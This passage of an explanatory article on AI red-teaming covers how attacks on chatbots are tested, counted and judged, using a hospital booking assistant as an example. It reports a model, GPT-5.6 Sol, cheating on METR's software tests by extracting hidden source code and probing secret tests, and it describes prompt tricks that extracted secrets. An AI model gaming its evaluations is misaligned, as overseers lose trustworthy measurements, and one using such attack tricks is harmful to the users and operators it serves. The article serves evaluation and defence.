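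Automated and manual attackers faced the same challenges, though the website replaced the model behind some of them during the study. The same automatic check decided whether a player had found the secret. An automated session contained 472.5 attempts on average, and a manual one contained eight. That difference alone could produce a large gap in success rates. If every attempt, automated or manual, had a 0.5% chance of success, a session of eight attempts would succeed about 4% of the time and a session of 472 would succeed about 91% of the time.

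Users also chose their own method, and those who write an attack program are probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. The researchers had to guess which sessions were automated. They started by classing sessions with more than 1,000 attempts as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. A player who gave up after three tries would therefore count as a manual failure. When two language models helped to classify the less obvious sessions, one identified 580 as automated and the other 881.

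The study also includes examples of what each approach does well. One player got the secret in 12 attempts by asking the model to write the answer to a riddle and promising to guess the riddle. In another challenge, an automated session tried to read a hidden database table called "concessions". It failed 613 times, more than most people would attempt, then succeeded by asking for "confessions" instead.

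Mulla and colleagues suggest that people should think of promising attacks and let programs try the variations, but their figures don't show that this works best. Users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who used only automation solved 76.9%. Users may have combined methods mainly on difficult challenges, so the figures don't show that combining them is worse either. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that built Crucible.

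*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why human and automated attackers are hard to compare. Many entrants in an open contest are beginners, so the average result understates what a good red team could do. Programs often make far more attempts than people, so their success rate per attempt can look poor even when they find more faults in less time. A fairer test might give both sides the same budget and the same model, then count the distinct faults each finds.

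### How companies recruit and pay attackers

Paying testers for each conversation, as Anthropic did on Mechanical Turk, encourages them to work quickly. Google paid its testers for their time, at or above the local living wage, so they had no financial reason to rush. Paying a bounty for each success encourages persistence, but it also encourages testers to choose easy targets if they are allowed to.

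*IH-Challenge* (2026) describes an exercise in which 127 remote workers in the United States received base pay plus a chance at bounties. Each worker was assigned ten combinations of a model and a type of task to attack, so they couldn't all choose the easiest target. The bounty on a combination was usually $510. The workers succeeded on about 36% of tasks with GPT-5-Mini, but on only 12% with a version trained to resist such attacks. They kept trying when the work got harder, averaging 33 attempts per task on GPT-5-Mini and 52 on the trained version. We can't tell whether the bounties made them persist, because nobody attacked the models without one.

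Contests can attract many more people. Gray Swan's relaunch in October 2026 included a challenge with new scenarios every week until November 2 and $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. About 15,000 people belong to the contest's online community, according to Kahn. The prize money averages $20 per member but goes to a few winners, so most contestants need other reasons to take part.

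Some organisers motivate people to take part by making red-teaming fun. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes a public web game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password, with stronger defences at higher levels. Players need the password to move on, so the game records which attacks worked without anyone having to grade them.

Gray Swan's public contest tests models with their safeguards on. To test models without safeguards, the company uses private contests with vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements. Since the relaunch, it has also offered beginners' challenges and training certificates, and it invites the best performers to work on tests for its clients. Contestants must supervise any AI agent they test, and they lose the right to compete if they ignore its misbehaviour.

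Microsoft is recruiting universities, researchers and experts from different regions through its External Red Team Alliance, which Siva Kumar presented in July 2026 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Most red-teaming for social harms uses English, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, so a company may know little about how its model fails in other languages. The regional experts could fill this important gap. Microsoft will still need employees who understand its products well enough to use what these outside partners report.

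Other teams are much smaller, with about seven to ten people in the groups that three university researchers described to Ren and colleagues.

### Psychological strain

Red-teamers have to read disturbing material and often have to write it too. A tester may spend hours pretending to be an abuser to check whether a chatbot will help one. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reported that little research existed on how this affects people, and a little over a year later *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* still described the research as limited.

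The closest evidence on red-teamers' mental health comes from content moderators, who review posts on social media and other platforms. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) measured moderators' mental health with established questionnaires and, in the United States, clinical interviews. The researchers didn't assess the moderators before they started work, so the study couldn't show that the job had caused their problems. The researchers think red-teamers could face similar risks if they see harmful material repeatedly, work under pressure and get too little support.

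The comparison between red-teamers and moderators is plausible, but moderators may have to watch recordings of real violence, while many red-teamers work with text and can choose their subjects. However, red-teamers have to invent some of the harmful material themselves.

Some testers already have mental health problems when they start. In Weidinger and colleagues' study, about a third of participants reported anxiety and 16% reported depression. The researchers gave them rest breaks and let them opt out of tasks. A company that surveys its testers only at the end can't tell which problems they already had, and it may have given the worst material to the people it was most likely to hurt.

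Anthropic took several precautions in its 2022 exercise after consulting experienced content-safety professionals. It warned the crowd workers about what they might see, let them avoid subjects that upset them and encouraged them to take breaks. For the separate job of reviewing other people's attacks, it paid at least $20 an hour and set up a group chat with the researchers. Reviewers could preview each conversation and skip it.

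The reviewers seemed to cope well. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated feeling upset at 0.31 on average and feeling attentive at 1.73, and some wrote that the work was fun. But Ganguli and colleagues received only 49 survey responses, from 15 people. Answering was voluntary, so anyone who disliked the work could have left without saying so. The survey also didn't cover the people who wrote the attacks, and it had no comparison group working without the precautions.

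The support testers get may depend on how they are employed. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) expects the hazards to vary widely with working arrangements. An employee may have a manager, colleagues and access to counselling, but someone who enters a contest from home may have none of these. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that research on supporting people who handle harmful material has focused on full-time moderators with more formal contracts, and that much less is known about crowd workers.

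Automation could reduce the number of people doing this work, but those who remain may be left with the worst tasks. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes a similar change in crowd work generally. As programs take over routine labelling, people increasingly get the sensitive material, including tasks that require simulating harmful behaviour.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) suggests that red-teamers deliberately step out of their role after each session, an idea it takes from other professions that involve playing a part. It also recommends giving testers more secure employment and reminding them that their work protects other people. These measures, except perhaps secure employment, are cheap compared with training a model. They are still proposals, and the paper calls for more research on red-teamers' mental health.

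## How an exercise is designed and what its results prove

Even good testers can produce a misleading result if the organisers choose the wrong target, allow too few attempts or don't clearly define failure. The easiest way to see these choices is to follow one exercise from start to finish.

### A hospital's appointment assistant

Suppose a hospital has built a chat assistant on a rented model. Patients can use it to book, move and cancel appointments, and to ask where to park or whether to skip breakfast before a blood test. The hospital wants to open it to all patients next month and gives six testers two weeks to attack it.

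Before anyone writes an attack, the hospital should settle which decision the results will inform. If no result could change the launch, it has little reason to pay for the exercise. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's AI evaluation institute that testers with limited time should first establish who will use the result and which results would change the next step. The hospital can open the assistant as planned, open it for bookings only, or delay. It writes down that a single leak of a patient's appointment will mean a delay, and that bad replies about symptoms will mean bookings only.

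The testers then imagine who might cause trouble. One is a man who wants to find out when his former wife will be at the hospital. He knows her name and date of birth, has a free evening and can't program. Another is a patient who means no harm but mentions, while rescheduling an eye test, that his chest has felt tight since the morning. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for planning an exercise includes whether the testers' resources match those of the real adversary. Testers with a week of computing time may find attacks the former husband could never manage, while those who have only five minutes will miss some that he could.

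The next step is to set the scope. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends testing the system the way users reach it, with the same filters, memory and connected tools, but cut off from live services. So the hospital makes a copy of its booking system and fills it with 500 invented patients. Testers may attack the chat, the login step and the link to the calendar. They leave out the telephone line and record the omission, because the former husband could also ring reception. Testing only the rented model would not reveal that the assistant remembers the previous patient's conversation on a shared tablet in the waiting room.

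The hospital counts as a leak any reply from which someone who hasn't logged in as the patient could learn that she has an appointment. "Reveals private information" would be too vague a definition, because graders could apply it differently. If the assistant replied that it couldn't discuss Ms Novak's cardiology appointment, one grader would count this as a refusal, while another would notice that the man asking had just learned about the appointment. For symptoms, a nurse lists 40 warning signs, and the assistant fails if a patient mentions one and its next reply doesn't tell the patient to get urgent help.

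An attempt is one new conversation of up to 20 messages. A program makes 3,000 attempts to extract an appointment, using 30 scripts with 100 variations each. The six testers also spend two days on their own attacks, since people and programs tend to find different faults.

The patients are invented, so the hospital can give them unusual surnames and have a program search the replies for those names. This catches plain leaks but not hints, so a language model checks the remaining replies. Two nurses then separately read every conversation the model flags, and 200 that it doesn't. Singapore AISI recommends a similar mix, with fixed rules for clear-cut criteria and AI judges for replies that need interpretation. It considers people the most reliable graders, but they can't read everything.

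The hospital also decides in advance when to stop. If it only wants to know whether a leak is possible, the testers can stop at the first confirmed one. To estimate how often leaks happen, they have to finish all 3,000 attempts. Without such a rule, a team under pressure may continue until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose the assistant leaks in 1% of attempts, and the team runs batches of 100 until one has no leaks, then reports that batch. Each batch has about a 37% chance of having no leaks, so the team has about a 75% chance of getting one within three batches, even if it repairs nothing.

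The record of a red-team exercise should let someone who wasn't there repeat it. It should include the model version, the assistant's standing instructions, the dates, the scripts, the graders' decisions and every transcript, including those of failed attacks. Published records usually contain much less. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful cases and trials.

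After two weeks, the program's 3,000 attempts have produced no leak. But when one of the testers tried to book the 10:40 slot in cardiology and asked why he couldn't have it, the assistant told him that Ms Novak had it. None of the 30 scripts had asked about an occupied slot. The hospital delays the launch, as its own rule requires.

### Where the definitions of harm come from

Many red-teamers don't write their own scripts or define failure themselves. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* draws on interviews with 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets, collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. Twelve had created their own dataset and ten had reused somebody else's.

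Practitioners who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm and seldom questioned it. One exception removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a well-known dataset, because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. The same model could therefore score differently on his version. Another practitioner chose mostly prompts about illegal activity because he thought fake news about celebrities was less serious. A third, who was building a dataset about social stigmas, included only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

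Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages and replies. Such an exercise would miss how a system responds when a patient who is rescheduling an eye test mentions chest pain halfway through the conversation. One of the three who studied longer conversations pointed out that a model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions but give them after several messages that hide the purpose.

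The practitioners also struggled to grade the replies. Some models first refused and then gave the harmful answer. Others gave incorrect instructions for building a bomb, and it wasn't obvious whether these should count as harmful. A researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different at home. None of the 22 practitioners had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming language models, although the hospital example suggests that a nurse could contribute a lot.

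Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the study is better evidence about research datasets than about how companies test their products. But the researchers first invited people whose work had the most downloads and citations, and other teams may well have copied those people's choices.

### What a clean result proves

The hospital's program found no leaks in 3,000 attempts. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent attempts, again 1 − (1 − p)^n, for different failure rates p.

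| How often the failure occurs | 1,000 attempts | 3,000 attempts | 30,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Once in 10,000 | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| Once in 100,000 | 1% | 3% | 26% |

Testers who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. If patients had 2,000 conversations a day with the assistant, that failure would occur about every five days.

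The same formula also gives the failure rates that a clean result rules out. A run of n attempts with failure rate p comes out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no leaks in 3,000 attempts, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 0.1%, which would still mean two leaks a day. If the true rate were higher, a run of this length would have come out clean less than 5% of the time.

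Medicine has used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise think an operation is safe because none of their patients has had a particular complication. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the doctors looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

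A test that finds no harmful replies can still be good evidence, but Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, argues that its value depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose a model produces harmful replies either 1% or 0.5% of the time. If 458 independent prompts produce none, the odds shift tenfold towards the lower rate. If the two possible rates are one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, the same shift takes 46,049 prompts. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 prompts, is big enough for the first comparison but far too small for the second. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and old, but it is useful because a team can do the calculation before paying for the test.

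Researchers are trying to learn more about very rare failures from each attempt. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, had a model begin many replies, then repeatedly shifted computation to the unfinished ones that looked most likely to end in the failure. In their experiments, this gave more reliable estimates than simply sampling replies over and over. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test question was to produce a bad reply. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added questions, so they could forecast failures for question sets up to about a thousand times larger than the one they tested. Such a forecast will be too optimistic if the public asks different kinds of questions from the testers.

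### Why red-teaming breaks the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the attempts are independent and representative of future use. Red-teaming usually breaks both assumptions, often on purpose.

The hospital's 3,000 attempts were 100 variations on each of 30 scripts. If one variation fails to get a name out of the assistant, the other 99 will probably fail too, so they add less information than 99 new ideas would. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per script and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the correlation is 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, and the 3,000 attempts are worth about 275 independent ones. The clean result then rules out only leak rates above about 1%, instead of 0.1%. The correction is approximate, but a clean result from related prompts is always weaker evidence than one from the same number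 of independent prompts.

Attempts by human attackers are even less independent, because people learn as they go. Kaur points out that a hundred messages from an expert count as one trial if the expert chooses each message based on the last reply. For a second trial, the hospital would need another tester to start from scratch without hearing what the first had tried.

The attempts aren't representative either. Red-teamers choose unusual messages because they expect those to cause trouble, so the failure rate in the exercise can be much higher than the rate among ordinary patients. It can also be lower, because the scripts left out the question about the 10:40 slot, which plenty of honest patients might ask. In both cases, the hospital can't convert its result into a number of leaks per day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) likewise says that a successful attack proves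 that the failure can happen, but not how often it does.

Kaur compared two popular attack datasets with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots. The attack prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. We'd expect this from sets designed to imitate attackers, and the prompts may be close to what real attackers send. This is hard to check because there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks.

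*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes using red-teaming to find failures and field testing to measure how common they are in regular use. The hospital could run a field test by having staff watch 200 volunteers make real bookings. The volunteers' attempts would be more representative of regular use than the scripts, but still far too few to measure how often a rare leak occurs.

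Adaptive attacks can find failures that fixed test cases miss. *CART* (2026) compares replaying a fixed set of test cases with an automated search that keeps rewording them in response to the model's behaviour. The search usually found more failures, and the gap was largest where the fixed cases had found almost none. A model that looked safe on the original wording often failed on a variation.

An expert's failed attack can be stronger evidence of safety than thousands of prompts that elicit no harm, but only if the expert would probably have broken an unsafe system. In Kaur's invented example, a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed set of prompts testing for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 replies would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong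 evidence. But if the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, finding nothing lowers the odds by only a third.

To learn how good its testers are, the hospital could plant leaks in several copies of the assistant and see how many the testers find. Including some copies without leaks would show how often they report a leak that isn't there. According to Kaur, AI developers routinely build models with a known dangerous ability but almost never publish how often their testers detect it. Even a good detection rate may overstate the testers' ability if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

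### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

An attack success rate depends on how many tries the attackers had, which requests they made and who judged the replies. If one company reports a rate of 5% and another reports 60%, the first company's model isn't necessarily safer.

The number of tries alone can greatly change an attack's reported success rate. Two teams testing the same attack on the same model could correctly report rates of 1% and 63% if the first allows one try and the second allows 100.

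*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and her colleagues at Microsoft Research, examines a published comparison that gave two attacks unequal numbers of tries. In that comparison, researchers reported that their own attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. The new attack varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. For each request, they collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, then used a program to pick out the most harmful of the 392. The older attack, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, got one reply. With 392 tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once on about 98% of requests, so the comparison can't show whether the new attack is better.

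Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat in their original wording, without using any attack. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study had tested 17 attack methods on this model with about 50 tries each, and the best had scored 88%. The two teams used different judges, so we can't compare the figures exactly, but much of the success that researchers credit to clever attacks may come from trying many times.

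Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten requests about political activity. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on requests like these mostly means that the model answered reasonable questions.

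The judge can also make two equally safe systems look different. Suppose two systems each give 50 harmful replies in 100. On the first, the judge catches 38 and wrongly flags 8 harmless replies, so the measured attack success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 45 and wrongly flags 15, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge classifies 80% of the replies correctly in both cases, so publishing its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

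In practice, AI judges do mark harmless replies as harmful. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people read 6,642 replies that an AI judge had marked as harmful, most of them produced by well-known attacks on four open models. They agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or about 22%. (The paper prints 78% next to that count, but its description of the ratings fits 22%.) Four other AI judges tested in the study did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. These mistakes especially inflate the measured success of attacks that produce thousands of replies and keep the one a judge rates most harmful, because a single false alarm is enough to count as a success.

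These were hard cases, because the sample left out every reply the first judge had considered safe, including obvious refusals. The judges would do better on an ordinary mixture of replies, and newer models may be better judges. But the judges made their errors on replies that looked harmful, which are the ones a red team cares about most.

A fair comparison of AI systems needs the same harmful requests, the same number of tries and a judge whose errors the testers have measured separately for each system and each kind of attack. The attacks can sometimes differ. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, published by ten governments' institutes in July 2026, says scoring should always be the same but prompts may differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do. The document doesn't cover red-teaming, but the same reasoning applies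 because an attacker will adapt to each model. Testers should be allowed to adapt too, within the same budget.

Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to red-teaming that looks for examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure how often it happens. The hospital learned something important from a single leak and didn't need a success rate to act on it.

### How METR got three results from one test

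In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR expresses the result as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent program. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the secret tests contained.

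METR therefore had to decide what to do with the tasks on which the model had cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both describe the same model on the same tasks. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

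This was a test of ability rather than red-teaming, but both kinds of test need a rule for deciding whether each transcript is a success or a failure, and the total depends on that rule. Suppose the hospital's assistant had refused 150 of the 3,000 attempts in words that confirmed the appointment. Its leak rate would have been 5% under the hospital's definition and zero under one that didn't count refusals as leaks.

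METR also suspects that the wording of the tasks affects how often a model cheats. It published all three estimates, so readers could see how much the counting rule mattered. A red team with many borderline replies could do the same.

### How to judge the exercise itself

The number of successful attacks found in an exercise depends on both how vulnerable the assistant is and how thorough the testing was. An empty list could mean that the assistant is safe or that the testers made little effort. To interpret the results, the hospital has to examine the exercise as well as the assistant.

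A red-teaming exercise can start with a map of the users, tasks, languages and harms that matter, with a count of the attempts for each combination. Singapore AISI recommends making this map before choosing test cases. An empty row for patients who write in Polish would be more useful to a hospital than a total of 3,000 attempts. Counting prompts can also exaggerate coverage. One practitioner in an interview study found that a dataset of more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of the same action in different words. No map is complete. For example, nobody would have included a row for occupied appointment slots before a tester thought to ask about one.

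A failure is reproducible if it appears again when somebody repeats the attack. If the question about the 10:40 slot reveals the name in eight of ten new conversations, the hospital has a reliable fault to repair. If it reveals the name only once in 500, the engineers may get lucky in later tests and wrongly think they have repaired it. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. The model gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had collected five replies to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would see a harmful reply.

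The effort an attack takes is also worth recording. In *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), an automated attacker broke a small model on all 45 test prompts. It needed 2.4 rounds on average for prompts that tested whether the model followed instructions, but only 1.1 for reasoning and tool use, a difference that the success rate doesn't show. The study is small and deliberately used a weak model. On a stronger model, anyone might find one attack by accident, while another might take a professional a week.

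Agreement between graders is easy to misread when nearly every reply gets the same verdict. Khandelwal's AI judges agreed with one another 80% to 87% of the time, but they marked almost everything as a failure, and two judges doing that at random would have agreed about as often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected from chance, was slightly below zero. The disagreements were more informative, because the three judges were unanimous on all 15 reasoning prompts but split on five of the 15 prompts about following instructions.

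The hospital has the opposite problem, since nearly all its conversations are harmless. If five of 3,000 contain a leak, a grader who passes everything will agree with a perfect grader 99.8% of the time and miss every leak. The two nurses should therefore check separately how often they agree on the suspicious conversations. If they often disagree on those, the definition of a leak probably needs rewriting before anyone relies on the count.

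People who know the setting have to judge how severe a failure is. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a report on a pilot that matched 17 organisations using AI with 16 testing firms, notes that less error is acceptable in a clinical application than in a customer-service chatbot. *CART* scores each failure by combining its severity with how far the damage would spread, how reliably the failure recurs and how confident the judge is. This score helps a team with hundreds of findings decide where to begin, but it could rank wrong parking directions for 500 patients above the leak of one woman's appointment to a man she is hiding from. Singapore AISI advises naming some failures as unacceptable whatever the system's overall score, as the hospital did when it decided that a single leak would delay the launch.

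The last measure is whether a repair holds up when the attack is retried. The number of attempts needed depends on how often the attack worked before the repair. If it worked one time in five, 20 failed attempts in a row are good evidence that the repair worked, since this would happen only about 1% of the time if the repair had no effect. If it worked one time in 100, 20 failures in a row would happen about 82% of the time even without a repair, and the hospital would need about 300 to reach the usual 95% standard.

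The testers should also try variations, such as asking who has just cancelled, or asking in Polish about another clinic. And they need to check that the repair hasn't broken anything, for example that a mother can still see her child's appointment.

Some repairs are much easier to verify than others. If engineers instruct the assistant not to mention other patients, somebody may still find a wording that gets round the instruction, and no number of failed attempts can rule that out. If they instead change the calendar so that it sends the assistant only whether a slot is free, the assistant never receives Ms Novak's name when somebody asks about 10:40, and the engineers can confirm this by reading what the calendar sends.

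## What happens when red-teaming comes last

The hospital delayed its launch because it had decided beforehand to do so if the assistant leaked even one appointment. Without that rule, a tester would have had to argue for the delay a few weeks before launch, against colleagues who had spent months building the assistant. Ren and colleagues interviewed red-teamers in China, some of whom had been through such arguments. They conclude that managers often resist the findings of a late test, so flaws stay in the product and the harm to users goes unnoticed until after release.

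### Who took part

Ren and colleagues found interviewees through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. They used the first two of 17 interviews to improve the questions. The other 15 made up the formal study and lasted 46 minutes on average. Of these 15 interviewees, six worked on AI risks inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for outside red-teaming firms, and two had joined government projects.

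Eleven of the 15 described red-teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described it just before public release. Apparently nobody described a test that began earlier. The five university researchers' answers are little evidence of how companies plan their work, because academics often study models that somebody else has already finished.

### How a finding can become a problem for the red team

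By the time a late test begins, the company has paid for a design and probably promised a launch date. A serious finding means more work and a delay. Managers therefore press the red team to be lenient, or they limit what it may attack, and the flaw remains. Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance.

Their clearest case is an AI system for predicting the weather. A tester from an outside firm said his team got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors connected to the AI. The team also produced entertaining fake reports of weather disasters, which managers at first thought might help promote the product on social media. Later the managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The tester said they wanted the blue team, which was defending the system, to win. But the blue team could not fix the weakness that let the red team force its way into the back-end systems,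 because it lay in the system's architecture.

An early review of the architecture might well have caught that weakness before the system was built. But the managers who stopped the attacks already knew about the flaw and had no fix for it. The paper doesn't report whether the system went into service with the flaw, or whether anyone told the people who would run it.

The second tester from an outside firm said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. This may have been the same exercise the weather tester described. The second tester was talking about a government project, and both men said their team had six people and mentioned false weather alerts. If so, the study has one clear example of managers asking testers to lose, rather than two.

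The third case is an app that lets people try on clothes and make-up virtually. An engineer who also did red-teaming simulated poor network connections and crowds of users sending commands and tricky questions at once. At first the results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, and the team came under a lot of pressure. A running joke at the company is that the product director and the red team are always on opposite sides.

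The push to launch may have helped here, since managers could pressure their own red team but not Apple. The engineer's phrase "in the beginning" suggests that the results improved. Much of this work was also ordinary performance testing, which most companies would do with or without a red team.

Some teams had a narrow scope from the start. The four members of the social media team that worked from a keyword list each monitored a different part of it. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. A chatbot that avoided those terms could pass this test and still give dangerous medical advice.

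The keyword lists are weak evidence about timing, because a team that ran the same list against the first prototype would miss the same medical advice. Ren and colleagues classify these cases separately, as "organisational mediocracy", meaning doing just enough to keep the regulator away. An engineer at an online retailer, for example, said her company wouldn't be the least compliant on AI safety but would aim to be the second least, since regulators were unlikely to single it out.

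The expert on the government chatbot also said that a manager told the testers to use their imagination and avoid attacks already described online, because the engineers would have fixed those. The only way to know whether they had is to try those attacks again.

### What the testers knew about users

Few of the interviewees had used research on users to decide which harms to look for. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague. One tester mentioned people who easily believe others, another teenagers whose mental state might suffer, and the engineer with the try-on app said "only consumers". A tester who can say only "teenagers" will have trouble working out what a 14-year-old would type or which replies would hurt her.

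Some late tests did include users. The tester whose boss had hinted that the defenders should win said his firm recruited particularly aggressive users and placed them among the professional red-teamers. The firm had also surveyed users and found that elderly people who had once received false information from an AI weather or disaster alert were unlikely to trust the technology again.

One team building an AI system for psychological therapy brought in psychologists at the mock-up stage, long before release, and again during testing. The psychologists suggested how to train the AI, but they didn't know how generative AI works and misjudged how users would react to it. Standard psychological questionnaires that work well in a clinic left users confused or dissatisfied when they came from an AI. Users were impatient with long lists of questions, so the team shortened the questionnaires.

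In this case the experts were involved early, but the gap remained until people tried the system. A company that brings in its experts six months earlier but still shows the product to users only at the end could make the same mistake. The shortened questionnaire that fixed the problem may also measure distress less accurately than the original, and the paper mentions no check of this. When test users showed signs of distress, staff offered to meet them in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up.

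All of this concerns what the testers knew, since the study didn't measure what operators know.

### Interns against senior engineers

On the government project, the six red-teamers were junior and faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. One red-teamer said the larger blue team put them under social pressure throughout, and that the boss had asked them early on not to be too harsh. In another organisation, the red team was four part-time interns. Senior engineers can easily ignore an intern who tells them the architecture is wrong, whether the red-teaming happens early or late.

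Small teams might make up for their size with automation. Eleven of the 15 interviewees had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones they had, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their work. The tools have probably improved since those interviews. The engineer at the online retailer said that companies trying to catch up with the market leaders had less computing power to spare for security.

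Some of the work also drove testers away. At the retailer, men who disliked checking AI-generated pornography moved to other tasks or resigned, and managers gradually gave all of that work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. Each tester who leaves takes some knowledge of how the system fails, which is a serious loss for a team of eight or ten.

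### Whether the timing is to blame

Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development. They expect that testers who start early will find harms before the company has spent too much to change course, and that coworkers will see them less as troublemakers. The argument is sensible, but the interviews can't test it because they include no group of systems that were red-teamed early.

Caring little about safety may lead a company to schedule the test last, staff it with interns and ignore the results. If so, running the test six months earlier would change little, because the junior staffing, the keyword lists and the wish to be second worst would remain. The weather case also has a commercial explanation, since an outside firm that embarrasses its client may not get another contract.

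Companies well beyond China often give this kind of work low priority. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people in companies who work on the fairness, safety or transparency of AI. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often put this work behind other AI development. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, 2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners across 23 countries, also finds that fairness often gets lower priority than other goals. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes red-teaming in industry as competing for time and attention within release cycles.

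These findings make it less likely that Ren and colleagues happened to study a few unusual Chinese companies. They don't help much to establish cause, because low priority could produce both late tests and ignored findings. Deng and colleagues also found that companies tend to consult users only after settling a product's main features. But several of the studies from 2024 and 2025 describe teams that look for possible bias while they are still defining the problem. Measuring what those teams' operators know could provide the missing comparison. Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment.

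Late findings can still lead a company to cancel a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Early testing can also miss serious problems. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview missed the model's worst behaviour.

One interview contains an argument against bringing the red team in early. A university researcher said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, and so attack where the defenders expect them. A red team that joins at the design stage will spend many more months with those developers. A company could reduce this risk by adding newcomers for the final round, and Ren and colleagues suggest involving outsiders.

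Late testing probably makes matters worse when the flaw is in the architecture, as it was in the weather system. But staffing and compliance culture seem to explain the vague ideas about users and the keyword lists at least as well as late testing does.

### The claim that late repairs cost a hundred times more

People who want earlier testing often add that a mistake that costs one dollar to fix in the design costs a hundred after release. The figure comes from ordinary software engineering and is much older than generative AI.

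Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, reported in 1976 and again in a 1981 textbook that software problems are more expensive to fix the later they are found. His data came from large projects at IBM, the telephone companies GTE and Bell Labs, and the defence contractor TRW. Boehm and Basili (2001) qualified the claim in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, writing that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than during requirements and design. They added "often" because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was more like 5 to 1. Good architecture could also greatly reduce the ratio in large systems by confining most repairs to small parts of the code.

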